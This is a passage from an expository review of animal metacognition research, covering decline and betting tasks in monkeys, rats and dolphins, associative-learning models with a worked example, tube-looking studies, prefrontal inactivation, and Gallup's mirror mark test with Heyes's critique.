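Natua's hesitation is equally hard to interpret. Smith and his co-authors note that the psychologist Edward Tolman saw rats look back and forth at a choice point and thought such behaviour might be a sign of consciousness. They say only that Natua may have been consciously struggling with the decision. Hampton thinks it safer to assume that Natua had no response ready, in which case the dolphin could have used his hesitation as a behavioural cue.

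Introspection also fits the results, but the experiment gives no reason to prefer it to the other explanations. Hampton gives the monkeys' density task the same four scores.

### How learned responses could produce the pattern

Several researchers have built mathematical models to find out whether ordinary learning could explain why animals decline hard trials. The models differ in detail, but in each the animal makes whichever response is strongest, so it declines when the primary responses are weak. In the density task, the "sparse" and "dense" responses are weakest near the boundary between the two, where the animal is often wrong. The decline response is equally strong at every density because its consequence never changes. The animal responds to how dense a box looks, and because perception is noisy, the same box can look a little denser on one trial than on another.

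Smith's own group published one of these models in 2008, having come to think that the associative account deserved a proper test. Crystal and Foote explain in *Metacognition in animals* that the model assumes a primary response is strongest for the clearest examples in the task, such as the sparsest and densest boxes, and weakens exponentially with distance from them. Its strength is e^(−*sd*), where *d* is the distance from the nearest clear example and *s* sets how quickly the strength fades. The simulated animal declines whenever this strength is below *t*, the constant strength of the decline response.

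In this version, declining gets its strength from food rewards. The group also simulated the density task, in which declining earns no food. In that simulation, the strength of the primary responses falls as the animal's error rate rises, and declining has a small constant strength because it is never punished. Both versions reproduced the target patterns almost exactly.

Michael Le Pelley's 2012 model learns its response strengths from the outcome of each trial. Crystal regards it as a general-purpose model and reports that it reproduced the main results of several experiments, including Hampton's with monkeys. Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti tailored their 2009 model more closely to particular procedures. Beran (2019), in *Animal Metacognition*, says that it could account for the data from the main perception and memory tasks of the time. Jozefowiez and his colleagues argued that the case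 for metacognition would be no stronger even if their model failed on newer experiments. They have a point, since another associative model might succeed, but the associative explanation is hard to disprove if sceptics about metacognition never have to name a model that works.

### A worked example

An invented example shows how the mechanism works. A monkey must judge whether a box is sparse (density levels 1 to 4) or dense (levels 5 to 8), and each level appears equally often. A correct answer earns 10 units of food, a wrong one earns nothing, and declining always earns 8. The monkey perceives the true level on half the trials. Its perception is off by one level on 40% of trials and by two levels on 10%, with errors equally likely in either direction.

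Over many trials, the monkey learns how much food it tends to get for answering, depending on how the box looks. Boxes that look like level 1 or 2 are always sparse, so answering "sparse" earns 10 units. Of the boxes that look like level 3, 95% are sparse, so the same answer earns 9.5 units on average. Of those that look like level 4, only 75% are sparse, so the average falls to 7.5. Declining earns 8, so the monkey learns to decline boxes that look like level 4. It declines those that look like level 5 for the same reason and answers all the others.

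On forced trials, the monkey gives whichever answer has earned more. The results for the sparse boxes follow, and those for the dense boxes mirror them.

| True level of the box | Declined when allowed | Accuracy, forced trials | Accuracy, chosen trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 25% | 95% | 100% |
| 4 | 70% | 75% | 83% |

As the boxes get harder, the monkey declines more often and the gap between chosen and forced accuracy grows. Noisy perception produces the gap. Out of 100 boxes at level 4, 25 look dense, and the monkey gets all of these wrong if it has to answer. When it can decline, it avoids 20 of the 25 errors because those boxes look like level 5, which is too close to the boundary. It also declines 50 boxes that it would have got right, and answers the remaining 30, getting 25 right.

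The gap appears even among boxes of the same density, so an experimenter could not remove it by holding the stimulus constant. An onlooker can see that the box is at level 4 but not which level it looks like to the monkey. The monkey therefore has information the onlooker lacks, but that information is an impression of the box, which the monkey combines with a record of past rewards.

Crystal and Foote would not call this metacognition, although one could call the record a crude estimate of the monkey's chance of being right. They reserve the word for behaviour that depends on a secondary representation, meaning one that is about a primary representation such as an impression of a stimulus. The monkey in the example responds to how the box looks and has no separate representation of how reliable that impression is.

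### Rats that could skip a duration test

Foote and Crystal's 2007 experiment with rats was among the results these models cast doubt on. A rat heard a noise lasting between 2 and 8 seconds and had to classify it as short (up to 3.62 seconds) or long (at least 4.42 seconds). The noises closest to those cutoffs were the hardest to classify.

Before each test, the rat poked its nose into one of two openings. The first led to the test, in which the rat pressed one of two levers to answer "short" or "long". A correct press earned six food pellets and a wrong one earned none. The second opening cancelled the test and earned three pellets. On about a third of trials, only the first opening was available, so the rat had to take the test.

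The rats declined more often when the duration was harder to classify. Their accuracy also fell with difficulty, and it fell further on tests they were forced to take than on tests they chose. Crystal had thought that ordinary processes such as associative learning and working memory could not produce both results without metacognition.

The design was better than the dolphin study's in that the rats chose whether to take the test before the levers appeared. Hampton therefore considered response competition excluded and behavioural cues unlikely. But the rats had already heard the noise when they chose, and Foote and Crystal did not test whether declining carried over to new durations, so the rats could have learned to decline after noises of intermediate length.

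Comparing accuracy on chosen and forced tests was supposed to answer this objection. Crystal and Foote trace the comparison to a 1999 study of pigeons by Inman and Shettleworth, who argued that an animal without metacognition would be equally accurate on both kinds of test. The 2008 model showed that this argument was wrong, and Crystal and Foote accepted that the model applied to their own rats.

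The reward for declining may also have mattered. A rat that declined got three pellets for certain, the same number it would earn on average by guessing. In another study, rats got no reward for declining, and they did not use the option selectively on hard trials. This suggests that the pellets may have given declining much of its appeal, but the two experiments differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove it.

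### Feedback delivered late and out of order

Experimenters can test the reward explanation by making it harder for an animal to learn which stimuli lead to errors. In a study published in 2006, monkeys judged whether an array contained more or fewer dots than a central number, which the experimenters changed each day. Declining a trial earned no reward and only brought up the next one, yet the monkeys declined the arrays closest to the central number. The same array could be easy one day and hard the next, so they could not have relied on a fixed list of arrays to avoid. But they got feedback as they went, so they could have learned a new list each day.

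Smith, Beran and two colleagues went further in another experiment that year. A monkey judged densities in blocks of trials and received no feedback until the end of each block. It then got all its rewards and time-outs together, in scrambled order, so it could not easily tell which box had produced which outcome. The experimenters then gave it new density tasks in which it had never had feedback after individual trials.

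One monkey still declined selectively, but its declines did not match its errors. It declined equally often at level 12, where it got 92% of its answers right, and at level 20, where it got only 22% right. The true boundary was at level 21. With two options, a score of 22% means the monkey usually called level 20 boxes dense, so it must have been using its own boundary, well below the true one. It seems to have declined most often around the point where it was torn between the two answers, even though it made more errors elsewhere.

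Smith's group fitted its reward-based model to these choices, and its predictions were off by an average of 5 percentage points. For another monkey, which had received feedback after every trial, a similar model was off by less than 2 points. If the first monkey had learned from its errors, it should have declined level 20 far more often than level 12.

This makes it unlikely that the monkey was avoiding particular densities because it had lost rewards on them, but does not rule out response competition, since the monkey could choose between all three options at once. Smith's group also acknowledged that only one monkey had shown the result. They added that the model could fit better if it assumed that the monkey remembered rewards for dense boxes better than those for sparse ones, though they thought this assumption was hard to justify. Crystal maintains that the 2008 model can explain results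 obtained with delayed and scrambled feedback.

### Whether declining is a different kind of response

Researchers can also test whether declining behaves like the other responses. If an animal declines middling boxes in the same way that it calls sparse boxes "sparse", conditions that affect one response should tend to affect the other. Beran, Smith and colleagues gave six capuchin monkeys two tasks with the same boxes. In one, the capuchins could earn food by choosing a "middle" response for boxes of medium density, and in the other they could decline those boxes. The monkeys used the middle response readily but hardly ever declined.

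The capuchins could clearly identify the boxes, so poor perception does not explain their failure to decline. Smith and his co-authors see such differences between species as evidence that declining takes more than the basic ability to form associations, which all these animals share. But the middle response earned food and declining did not, which could also explain the difference. Crystal adds that a failure may only mean that researchers have not yet found the right test, and he cites a later study in which how often capuchins declined depended on the risk.

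In a more direct experiment, published in 2013, two macaques named Murph and Lou performed a memory task alongside the density task. Smith's group reasoned that if the "sparse" and "dense" responses were well-learned habits, they should need little working memory, the short-term store people use to keep a phone number in mind while dialling. If declining depended on a more deliberate process, the extra load should disrupt it. The memory task did disrupt declining, but it left the "sparse" and "dense" responses largely unaffected.

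Two years later, a brain-imaging study of people performing a similar task also found a difference. Declining activated a broad network, including parts of the prefrontal and parietal cortex. Correct "sparse" and "dense" responses produced more activity in visual areas and in deeper structures such as the caudate nucleus, which the researchers associate with learned responses. Smith and his co-authors predict that scans of macaques will show the same broad network for declining, but had no such scans when they wrote.

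The memory-load experiment is good evidence that declining depends on something that the other two responses don't require. Smith's group predicted the result, whereas an associative model could describe it only after the fact. Suppose that the memory load reduced the value of declining in the worked example from 8 units to 7. The monkey would then stop declining and answer every box as it does on forced trials, but the model gives no reason to expect that reduction. Even so, keeping track of three options might need working memory whether or not one of them depends on monitoring.

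### Whether a model that fits can settle the question

For years, researchers treated a good fit by an associative model as a reason to reject metacognition, according to Smith and his co-authors, who call the models "psychologically empty". A person could consciously notice they were unsure, decline the trial for that reason and still produce choices that an associative model would fit perfectly. The fit would not show what the person had experienced or how they had decided.

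Smith's group made a fairer comparison by fitting two models, each with two adjustable parameters, to about 3,000 trials from one macaque. One model was associative. The other assumed that the monkey monitored its uncertainty, set two cut-off points along the density scale, and declined the trials that fell between them. The associative model's predictions were wrong by 1.9 percentage points on average, and the monitoring model's by 1.4.

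That small advantage does not show that the monkey was monitoring itself. Algebra shows why such models are hard to tell apart. In the 2008 model, the simulated animal declines when e^(−*sd*) is less than *t*, or equivalently when *d* is greater than ln(1/*t*)/*s*. The group had fitted this model to simulated choices on a scale of 71 durations, with *s* at 0.098 and *t* at 0.110. These values put the threshold 22.5 steps from each end of the scale, so the animal declines anything between about 23.5 and 48.5.

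The simulated choices came from a cut-off model that declined everything between 23 and 49. The two models are almost the same rule, one in terms of response strength and the other in terms of cut-off points. No number of trials of this kind could show which description was psychologically correct. Smith is therefore right that a fit does not show that an animal's behaviour is associative. But describing the cut-offs as levels of confidence does not make the cut-off model metacognitive.

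Crystal says the associative models were meant to show that a result can occur without metacognition, and so doesn't prove it, rather than to describe exactly what goes on in an animal's mind. He and Foote also cite Morgan's canon to put the burden of proof on those who claim metacognition. Someone who rejects the canon could accept Crystal's first point and still leave open whether metacognition produced the result. Crystal also asks researchers to specify a model of metacognition in as much detail as the associative ones, then look for experiments where the two predict different results. The delayed-feedback and memory-load experiments were steps in that direction, because at least one simple associative account predicted a different result.

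By 2019, Beran thought most researchers no longer believed that associative learning alone could explain all the animal results, though Crystal remained cautious. The philosopher Peter Carruthers and the psychologist David Williams were among those who now raised a different objection. They accept that monkeys make flexible, controlled decisions, but think a monkey that declines a hard trial is estimating the risk of a bad outcome, without representing its own state of mind.

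Beran describes an experiment that Carruthers and Williams ran with colleagues to support this view. Autistic and non-autistic people did equally well on a task in which they could decline hard trials, but the autistic participants did worse when they had to judge their own confidence explicitly. How well a person did on one task had little or no relation to how well they did on the other. Carruthers and Williams conclude that the monkeys' task does not measure genuine metacognition. The philosopher Joëlle Proust calls what it measures "procedural" metacognition, because she thinks an animal can monitor how well it is doing without having any concept of a mental state.

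## Monkeys asked to judge before the test, after it and on new tasks

Natua and the monkeys that judged pixel density had all the response options available when they declined a trial. In 2001, Hampton published an experiment in which rhesus monkeys had to decide whether to take a test before they saw it. A monkey saw a picture on a touchscreen. The picture disappeared, and after a delay two icons appeared. Touching one started a memory test, in which the monkey had to find the picture among four. It earned a favourite food if it was right and nothing if it was wrong. Touching the other icon skipped the test and always earned a less attractive food. On a third of trials only the first icon appeared, so the monkey had to take the test.

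Hampton first lengthened the delay until the monkeys scored between chance and perfection, so they sometimes remembered the picture and sometimes forgot it. They were more accurate on tests they chose to take than on tests they were forced to take. Crystal (2019) reproduces the results of one monkey that declined the test more often after long delays. As the delays grew, it also began to score higher on chosen tests than on forced ones.

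Hampton then varied the delay, and the monkeys declined more tests after long delays than after short ones. On some trials he also left out the picture, so the monkeys waited through the delay with nothing to remember. They declined the great majority of these tests.

Because the monkeys chose before the four pictures appeared, neither response competition nor hesitation over the pictures can explain their choices. The pictures also changed every day, so the monkeys couldn't learn which ones were hard.

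The trials without a picture rule out distractions during the delay, such as noises and itches, as the monkeys' cue for declining. Distractions were no more likely when there was no picture, so a monkey that had learned to decline after them would have declined the tests on those trials no more often than usual. Hampton leaves open the narrow possibility that a monkey can tell from its posture or arousal whether it is being attentive, and declines when it isn't. This would explain the trials without a picture only if seeing the picture made the monkey attentive.

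These changes show that the monkeys could apply the decline option sensibly to unfamiliar trials. They are weaker evidence of a private signal, because an onlooker could also see that no picture had appeared, or time the delay with a watch. The evidence for such a signal comes mainly from the difference in accuracy between chosen and forced tests, which Hampton found before he began to vary the delay.

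The response-strength models can also reproduce that gap. A decision driven by memory strength in this way could still count as introspection for Hampton, but Crystal and Foote would not call it metacognition.

### Raisins under cups

Templer (2009), in *Memory Monitoring in Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta)*, tried similar changes in a task more like foraging. She and Hampton published a version of the work in 2012. An experimenter hid two raisins under one of four cups while the monkey watched, then blocked its view. After a delay, the monkey could turn over one cup or slide open a panel that always covered a single raisin. A monkey that guesses among the four cups gets half a raisin on average, so it should decline unless it has at least an even chance of being right. The experimenter wore a darkened face shield so that the monkeys could not follow a glance to the right cup, as Hans had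 followed his questioners' head movements.

The six monkeys got 80% right on the tests they chose to take and 61% on forced ones. Templer found a simpler explanation than memory monitoring for this gap. The monkeys did better when the raisins were under one of the two nearer cups, and they declined more often when the raisins were under a farther one. When she analyzed near and far cups separately, accuracy on chosen and forced tests did not differ significantly for either. The monkeys might just have learned that they were less likely to succeed with the far cups, which an outside observer could also have noticed.

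Templer designed three further experiments to rule this out. In one, the experimenter sometimes hid no raisins under the cups. The monkeys declined 96% of these tests and 31% of ordinary ones, and the difference was clear from the first session. Two of the monkeys never took a test after seeing no raisins, so they could not have learned to avoid such tests by failing them.

The next experiment varied the delay. Accuracy on forced tests fell from 92% after 3 seconds to 29% after 96 seconds, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The monkeys declined fewer than 1% of tests after the short delay and 91% after the long one. Because the delay is a public cue, comparing chosen and forced tests after the same long delay is more informative. But the monkeys declined so often after the long delay that there were few chosen tests to compare. Only two of the six monkeys did significantly better on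 the tests they chose, and one of those two had chosen just one test.

Templer also tested whether the monkeys declined trials because they were odd rather than hard, since most of the odd trials so far had been both. In some trials, the experimenter did something odd that made the test easier, lifting the cup a second time so that the monkey saw the raisins again before the delay. The monkeys declined 33% of these tests, compared with 56% of ordinary ones, so they were not just avoiding anything unusual.

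The results for individual monkeys are less consistent. The second look significantly improved the accuracy of four monkeys, and three of them also declined the test significantly less often after it. But another monkey's rate of declining fell from 66% to 40%, although the second look had no significant effect on its accuracy. It may have been responding to the second look itself rather than to a better memory.

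*Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* extended the method to a more complex kind of memory. Monkeys saw five pictures one after another and then picked which of two had come first. They made more mistakes when the two pictures had appeared close together in the list, and they declined those tests more often. The pictures themselves did not show how far apart they had been, so the monkeys could not have judged the difficulty from the test alone.

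Brown, Basile and colleagues, in *Dissociation of memory signals for metamemory in rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta)*, measured how much it matters whether monkeys can see a memory test when they decide whether to take it. Eight monkeys chose before the four pictures appeared in some sessions and while looking at them in others. They were more accurate on chosen tests than on forced ones in both cases, but the gap was larger when they could see the pictures. Brown and colleagues think that the monkeys relied on working memory when they chose in advance, and that seeing the pictures gave them a second signal, how familiar each one looked. Response competition between touching a picture and declining the test might also have widened the gap, although the pictures did not respond to touch until the monkey had decided. It cannot explain the gap when the monkeys chose in advance.

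All these experiments tested monkeys on things they had seen at most a few minutes earlier. Hampton, Engelberg and Brady (2020), in *Explicit memory and cognition in monkeys*, conclude that monkeys can monitor some of their memories, but find no evidence yet that they can monitor long-term ones, as a psychologist does when she checks whether she remembers the title of Skinner's first book.

### Betting after the answer

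Kornell, Son and Terrace, in *Transfer of Metacognitive Skills and Hint Seeking in Monkeys* (2007), had monkeys judge each answer after giving it but before learning whether it was right. The monkeys did this by choosing between two icons, one for a high bet and one for a low bet. A high bet won three tokens if the answer was right and lost three if it was wrong, while a low bet always won one. The monkeys received food when they had collected enough tokens. If *p* is the probability that an answer is right, a high bet earns 3*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 6*p* − 3 tokens on average, so it beats the low bet only when *p* is above two-thirds.

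Two monkeys learned to bet on their perceptual judgments of line length, number of items and circle size. They then moved to a memory task, in which they saw six pictures one at a time, followed by nine pictures together, only one of which had been among the six. The monkey touched a picture and then placed its bet. From the first day, the monkeys bet high more often after picking the right picture than after picking a wrong one.

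The monkeys could not have carried over a rule about lines or circles to the memory task, so Hampton considers environmental cues excluded. He also excludes response competition, because the monkeys had finished answering before they could bet. But by then they had also experienced how long the answer took. Kornell and colleagues found that slow answers tended to be wrong and that the monkeys tended to bet low after them. A monkey could have learned in the perceptual tasks that slow answers lose tokens, and the same rule would have worked in the memory task. Changing the task therefore controls only for cues that differ between the tasks. Someone timing the answers could have placed similar bets. Excluding this explanation would require showing that the monkeys still bet higher on right answers than on wrong ones that took equally long.

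Response times might also explain an odd result from 1998, when Smith's group gave two monkeys, Abel and Baker, lists of four random shapes to remember. The monkeys then saw a single shape and could either judge whether it had been on the list or decline to answer. They remembered the first and last shapes best, as people do, and they declined more often when the test shape came from the middle of the list. Yet both declined most often when the shape had not been on the list. Abel often got these shapes wrong, so he had good reason to decline them, but Baker usually got them right. Hampton suggests that Baker may have declined them because he was slow to reject unfamiliar shapes.

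Kornell and colleagues also let their monkeys ask for hints in exchange for a less desirable reward. A monkey had to learn to touch four pictures in a fixed order, and on half the trials it could touch an icon that highlighted the next correct picture. If it did, it received a banana-flavoured pellet for finishing the sequence instead of an M&M. The monkeys asked for fewer hints over four sessions as they learned each order. Asking for a hint goes beyond declining a test, because the monkey seeks the information it lacks. However, an observer could also have predicted that the monkeys would need less help by counting the sessions, and the hint icon was available alongside the pictures, so response competition is again a possible explanation.

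### Looking into the tubes

Declining and betting usually take a lot of training, which gives the animal many chances to learn cues. In 2001, Call and Carpenter introduced a task that needs much less training. An experimenter hides food in one of several opaque tubes, either in view of the animal or behind a barrier. The animal can choose only one tube, but it can first bend down and look through them. Children, chimpanzees and orangutans looked more often when they had not seen where the food went, and later studies found the same in bonobos, gorillas and rhesus monkeys.

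In *Spontaneous Metacognition in Rhesus Monkeys* (2016), Rosati and Santos gave 120 monkeys a single trial each. Monkeys that had watched the experimenter appear to hide the food tended to go straight to the right place. If something had blocked their view, they were more likely to peer into a central spot where they could check both possible hiding places. Because each monkey had only one trial, it could not have learned during the experiment that looking helps.

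The apes might, however, have been looking around until they saw food and then reaching for it, without checking what they knew. Subias and colleagues describe two findings against this "general search" explanation. Apes that could use sound to find food looked less often when the experimenter shook the right tube so the food rattled. When looking took more effort, apes cut back sharply on unnecessary looks but still looked when they had not seen the food go in.

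A third finding is that apes rarely choose the last of three tubes without looking into it, even after finding the other two empty. An animal that searches until it sees food would behave the same way. Apes may also find it hard to work out the answer by elimination, or be unable to monitor knowledge they have gained in this way.

Hampton's 2009 ratings included these four experiments:

| Experiment | Environmental cues | Behavioural cues | Response competition |
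|---|---|---|---|
| Hampton's accept-or-decline test (2001) | Excluded | Unlikely | Excluded |
| Betting after the answer | Excluded | Possible | Excluded |
| Looking into tubes | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible |
| Declining shapes from a list (1998) | Excluded | Possible | Possible |

Response competition was still possible in the tubes task because the animal could look and reach at almost the same time. A strong urge to reach for food it had seen being hidden could have kept it from looking.

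Researchers have tested this by offering a more attractive reward, which should strengthen the urge to reach and so make the animal look less. According to Subias and colleagues, neither apes nor macaques looked less. In the one published ape study of this kind, the apes looked unnecessarily more often when the food was better, as a person might double-check something important. Subias and colleagues still think response competition could play a part, because the apes may enjoy looking at good food.

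Chimpanzees also look again when new evidence contradicts an earlier choice. O'Madagain and colleagues let them choose between two boxes, one holding a larger piece of food, and then turned the boxes so that a lens made the pieces appear larger or smaller. When this second view conflicted with the first choice, the chimpanzees peeked in from the top before making their final choice. Five-year-old children did the same, but three-year-olds did not.

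### Seven hypotheses about looking again

In 2015, Basile, Hampton and colleagues used a computer version of the tubes task to compare seven explanations. A monkey saw a location or a photograph that it had to remember. It could then take the memory test at once or look at the answer again first. Six of the explanations did without memory monitoring:

- **Behavioural cues:** the monkey has learned to look again whenever it notices itself hesitating or fidgeting.
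- **Rote learning:** training has taught it to look again on certain kinds of trial, whatever it remembers.
- **Violated expectations:** a trial that leaves out the usual view of the answer is surprising, and the surprise sets off a search.
- **Response competition:** it looks again because it has no strong tendency to give any answer.
- **General search:** it keeps looking until the answer is in sight and then responds to what it sees.
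- **Posture:** it keeps its body pointed towards the right place during the delay, and looks again if it has lost that position.

Only the seventh explanation, that the monkey looks again when it detects that its memory is poor, found repeated support in the results. Hampton and colleagues likewise report that the experiments led Basile's group to reject many alternatives.

The task weakens some of the six explanations. For example, when a monkey had to remember a photograph instead of a location, pointing its body at one part of the screen would not obviously have helped. Brown and colleagues later addressed response competition more directly by offering the second look before the test pictures appeared. As in their decline task, the monkeys scored higher on tests they chose to take at once than on tests where they had no option to look again. The advantage was again larger when they could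 see the test while choosing.

### Disrupting the judgment without the memory

If a monkey declines or bets low only because its memory is weak, then anything that leaves its memory intact should also leave these choices unchanged. Miyamoto and colleagues tested this in 2017 and 2018 by temporarily inactivating areas of the frontal cortex in monkeys that judged their memory after each test. Hampton and colleagues report that the monkeys remembered as accurately as before, but their judgments about their memory became worse. Subias and colleagues cite similar results for judgments about both perception and memory in monkeys with an impaired dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region in the upper outer part of the frontal lobe.

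One study they cite is Cai and colleagues' *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection*, which measured a monkey's confidence by how long it would wait for a possible reward after answering. Four monkeys did a memory task and a perception task, and Cai's group scored them with a ratio called meta-*d*′/*d*′. The denominator, *d*′, measures how well a subject can tell the alternatives apart. The numerator, meta-*d*′, is the *d*′ that would account for how well the subject's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. A ratio of zero means that confidence carries no information about accuracy, and a ratio of one means that it is as informative as task performance would predict. The ratio was above zero for every monkey on both tasks. Because the ratio takes task performance into account, researchers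 can use it to look for changes in confidence that are not just changes in ability.

These results fit the experiment with Murph and Lou, in which extra memory load disrupted declining but largely spared the other responses. They add to that evidence because the researchers intervened directly in the brain, much as others now alter activations in language models. The results are hard to explain if the judgment is only the memory acting on behaviour.

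An earlier study had suggested that a separate monitoring system might not be necessary. In 2009, Kiani and Shadlen recorded from the parietal cortex of monkeys that judged which way a cloud of dots was moving and could decline hard trials. The neurons that reflected the monkey's decision also reflected its confidence. Hampton and colleagues point out that neurons elsewhere could still have been doing the monitoring. Recordings can show that confidence can be read from certain neurons, but not whether the monkey's choice depends on them.

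The inactivation studies don't show what information the frontal cortex uses. In the memory studies that Hampton and colleagues review, the monkeys made their judgments after answering, when they could have noticed how slowly they had responded. Inactivation might have stopped them from using either that cue or the strength of the memory. Having the monkeys make their judgments before the test would help to distinguish between these possibilities.

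### Being unsure and representing that one is unsure

Even if a private signal does control a monkey's choices, behaviour can't easily show whether the animal knows that it is in a certain state or is simply in it, according to the psychologist Josef Perner. A monkey that hasn't seen where the food was hidden could look into the tubes because it doesn't know the location, without representing itself as ignorant.

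Carruthers has suggested that ignorance may make the animal curious, so it looks, and that a difficult test may make it anxious, so it escapes by declining. The animal doesn't have to think about its own knowledge in either case, just as a thirsty animal can drink without thinking that it is thirsty. Subias and colleagues trace this disagreement to two conceptions of metacognition. Carruthers and Perner mean the ability to apply concepts such as "know" and "believe" to oneself, which belongs with the ability to attribute thoughts to others. A monkey without these concepts would not have metacognition in this sense, however well it placed its bets.

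The reply is that Proust's procedural metacognition needs no such concepts. It relies on feelings of knowing, uncertainty or confidence that guide what the animal does next. A car's fuel gauge is a rough comparison. It monitors the fuel without having a concept of fuel, and it counts as a gauge because its reading is separate from the fuel, depends on it and can be wrong. An engine that stops because the tank is empty is affected by the lack of fuel but doesn't monitor it.

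Monkeys' confidence can be wrong in this way. Ferrigno and colleagues found in 2017 that it depended on both how easily the monkeys could process the pictures and how well they remembered them. People make similar mistakes. Rhodes and Castel showed in 2008 that people expect to remember words better in large print, although print size makes no difference. Subias and colleagues take these illusions and the prefrontal results as support for the idea that rhesus monkeys have procedural metacognition, since the monkeys can remember something and yet behave as if they did not.

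That answers part of Perner's challenge, because if confidence and memory can vary separately, a confident choice depends on more than the memory itself. But the illusions also show that monkeys partly judge their memory by how the pictures look, which is a public cue, and they don't show that a monkey has any concept of remembering. Procedural metacognition is enough if we are asking whether behaviour depends on information about the animal's own state, and Carruthers and Perner are asking for a further ability. Carruthers's suggestion about anxiety is a more direct rival, since the delay or some other public cue might make an animal anxious. The anxiety would then be real, but the animal would learn nothing from it that an onlooker could not know.

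### Which species succeed

The evidence is strongest for rhesus monkeys, which have declined tests, bet on their answers and looked again in many versions of these tasks. All the great apes look into tubes more often when they need to. The results for capuchins, monkeys from Central and South America, are much weaker, even with the same procedures used for rhesus monkeys. Some capuchins look into tubes more often when they need to, but only under some conditions. Subias and colleagues cite one study in which capuchins judged their confidence accurately without a competing response, but consider the question unsettled. Hampton and colleagues describe the evidence from pigeons and dogs as weak, and the evidence from rats as limited but comparatively strong.

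Like the capuchins' failure to decline density trials, these failures are some evidence against the simplest associative explanations, since all these animals can learn by association. In one task, monkeys and pigeons could press a button to reveal a hidden picture before being tested on it. Sometimes the picture was already visible, so they could go straight to the test. The monkeys adjusted their use of the button accordingly, but the pigeons did not. The pigeons' failure is surprising if the task requires only a response to what is on the screen.

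Hampton finds this argument tempting but premature, because species also differ in attention, impulse control and motivation. A capuchin that grabs the nearest tube may know that it has not seen the food. The procedure can also explain a failure. Templer was surprised that orangutans, which do look into tubes when they need to, had shown no evidence of monitoring in a cup task like hers. In that study, the experimenter moved the cups after the orangutan had decided to take the test, so an orangutan could have remembered where the food was, accepted the test and then lost track of the cup. The study also used only two cups and no delay, so the orangutans may rarely have forgotten where the food was and had little reason to decline the test.

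## The mirror mark test and the dispute over what it shows

A monkey that declines a hard test may be using information about its own memory. Telling its own body from another animal's is a different ability, which researchers have mostly studied with mirrors. Many animals treat their reflection as a stranger. In *The Self-Concept and Other Daemons*, Epstein and Koerner (1986) mention chaffinches that attack their reflections in the hubcaps of parked cars, sometimes until they are exhausted.

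In 1970, the psychologist Gordon Gallup reported that chimpanzees can stop treating their reflection as another chimpanzee. As Gallup explains in *Self-Recognition in Primates* (1977), he kept each chimpanzee alone with a full-length mirror for ten days. At first they bobbed, called and made threats, as they would toward another chimpanzee. After two or three days they began to use the mirror to groom parts of their bodies they couldn't otherwise see, pick food from their teeth and make faces.

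Gallup thought they had recognised themselves, but he worried that other people would not trust his impression. He therefore devised what is now known as the mark test:

1. He removed the mirror, anaesthetised each chimpanzee and painted a red dye on one eyebrow ridge and the top of the opposite ear. An unconscious animal could not notice him doing this.
2. He chose a dye that had no smell and that he could not feel on his own skin, and he put it where the chimpanzee could not see it without a mirror.
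3. After the chimpanzees woke, he counted how often they touched the marks in 30 minutes without a mirror. This showed how often they would touch them by chance, or because they could feel the dye after all.
4. He brought back the mirror and counted for another 30 minutes.
5. He also marked chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror. If the sight of a red-marked face was enough to make a chimpanzee touch its own, these animals should have done so too.

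Epstein and Koerner report that the four chimpanzees touched the marks only once in total without the mirror. With the mirror, each touched the marks 4 to 10 times, and some then inspected their fingers. The two chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror did not touch the marks.

Gallup gave macaques the same test, and they failed even after three weeks with a mirror. He later gave one macaque more than 2,400 hours with a mirror over five months, and it failed too. He concluded that chimpanzees have a concept of self and that monkeys may not.

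### Whether the chimpanzees were only waking up

Every chimpanzee spent the first half hour without the mirror and the second with it. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed in 1994 that the chimpanzees touched their faces more in the second half hour because the anaesthetic was wearing off. Her *Self-recognition in primates* (1995) cites an estimate that a chimpanzee touches its face about six times in five minutes. At that rate it would touch its face some 37 times in half an hour, and a few touches could easily land on the marks by chance. The researchers who made that estimate counted only 0.3 touches in five minutes for monkeys, which might be why monkeys fail the test. Gallup and a colleague later counted 4.2 for monkeys, but they had studied different species in different conditions.

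Heyes also pointed out that the effect was often small. In one study, 30 chimpanzees touched their marks 2.5 times on average without the mirror and 3.9 times with it, and individual scores varied widely. In another, 11 chimpanzees averaged 3.3 touches without the mirror and 2.9 with it, and only one touched its marks more with the mirror.

The chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror are a problem for this explanation, because they were also recovering from anaesthesia but never touched their marks. Heyes thought this control was inadequate. Discussing a different comparison, she suggested that chimpanzees touch themselves less when they are busy reacting to what looks like another chimpanzee, and the same could have happened here.

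Gallup and several colleagues replied in *Further Reflections on Self-Recognition in Primates* (1995). Among other things, they cited four studies in which apes had passed without anaesthesia. Heyes answered that in three of these the animals could have felt the marks or seen them directly, and that the fourth gave no figures.

She then described an experiment that would settle the matter. Researchers would count touches to the marked eyebrow and ear and to the unmarked ones, with and without the mirror. If the chimpanzees were only waking up, touches to both should rise together. If they were using the mirror, they should favour the marked ones only when the mirror was there. She wanted nobody in the room during the test, in case an observer unintentionally cued the chimpanzees, as the questioners had done with Clever Hans.

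In 1997, Daniel Povinelli, Gallup and colleagues published a comparison of this kind, *Chimpanzees recognize themselves in mirrors*. *The Mirror Test*, by Gallup, Anderson and Shillito, reports that the chimpanzees touched the marked eyebrow and ear almost exclusively, and only after seeing themselves in the mirror. They touched the marks most just after the mirror appeared and then lost interest, whereas touching caused by recovery from anaesthesia should have increased over time.

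This is good evidence that some chimpanzees can use a mirror to find a mark on their own faces. It does not count against Heyes's further claim that an animal could do this without any concept of self.

### Pigeons that found a hidden dot

Robert Epstein, Robert Lanza and B. F. Skinner had already made a similar point with three pigeons in 1981. As Epstein describes in *On Pigeons and People* (1981), they taught the birds two skills in 10 to 15 hours of training. With no mirror present, they stuck blue dots on parts of each pigeon's body that it could see and rewarded it for pecking them. Separately, they flashed a blue dot on the wall while the pigeon was facing a mirror, and rewarded the bird for turning round and pecking the place where the dot had been. They never put a dot on a pigeon's body while a mirror was present.

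For the test, the experimenters stuck a dot on each pigeon's breast and fitted a bib that hid the dot whenever the bird lowered its head, so the pigeon could see the dot only in the mirror. In three minutes with the mirror covered, none of the birds pecked at the dot. In the three minutes after the experimenters uncovered it, the birds pecked towards the hidden dot 29 times in all, with no reward. One bird also wore the bib without a dot, and it didn't peck when the mirror was uncovered.

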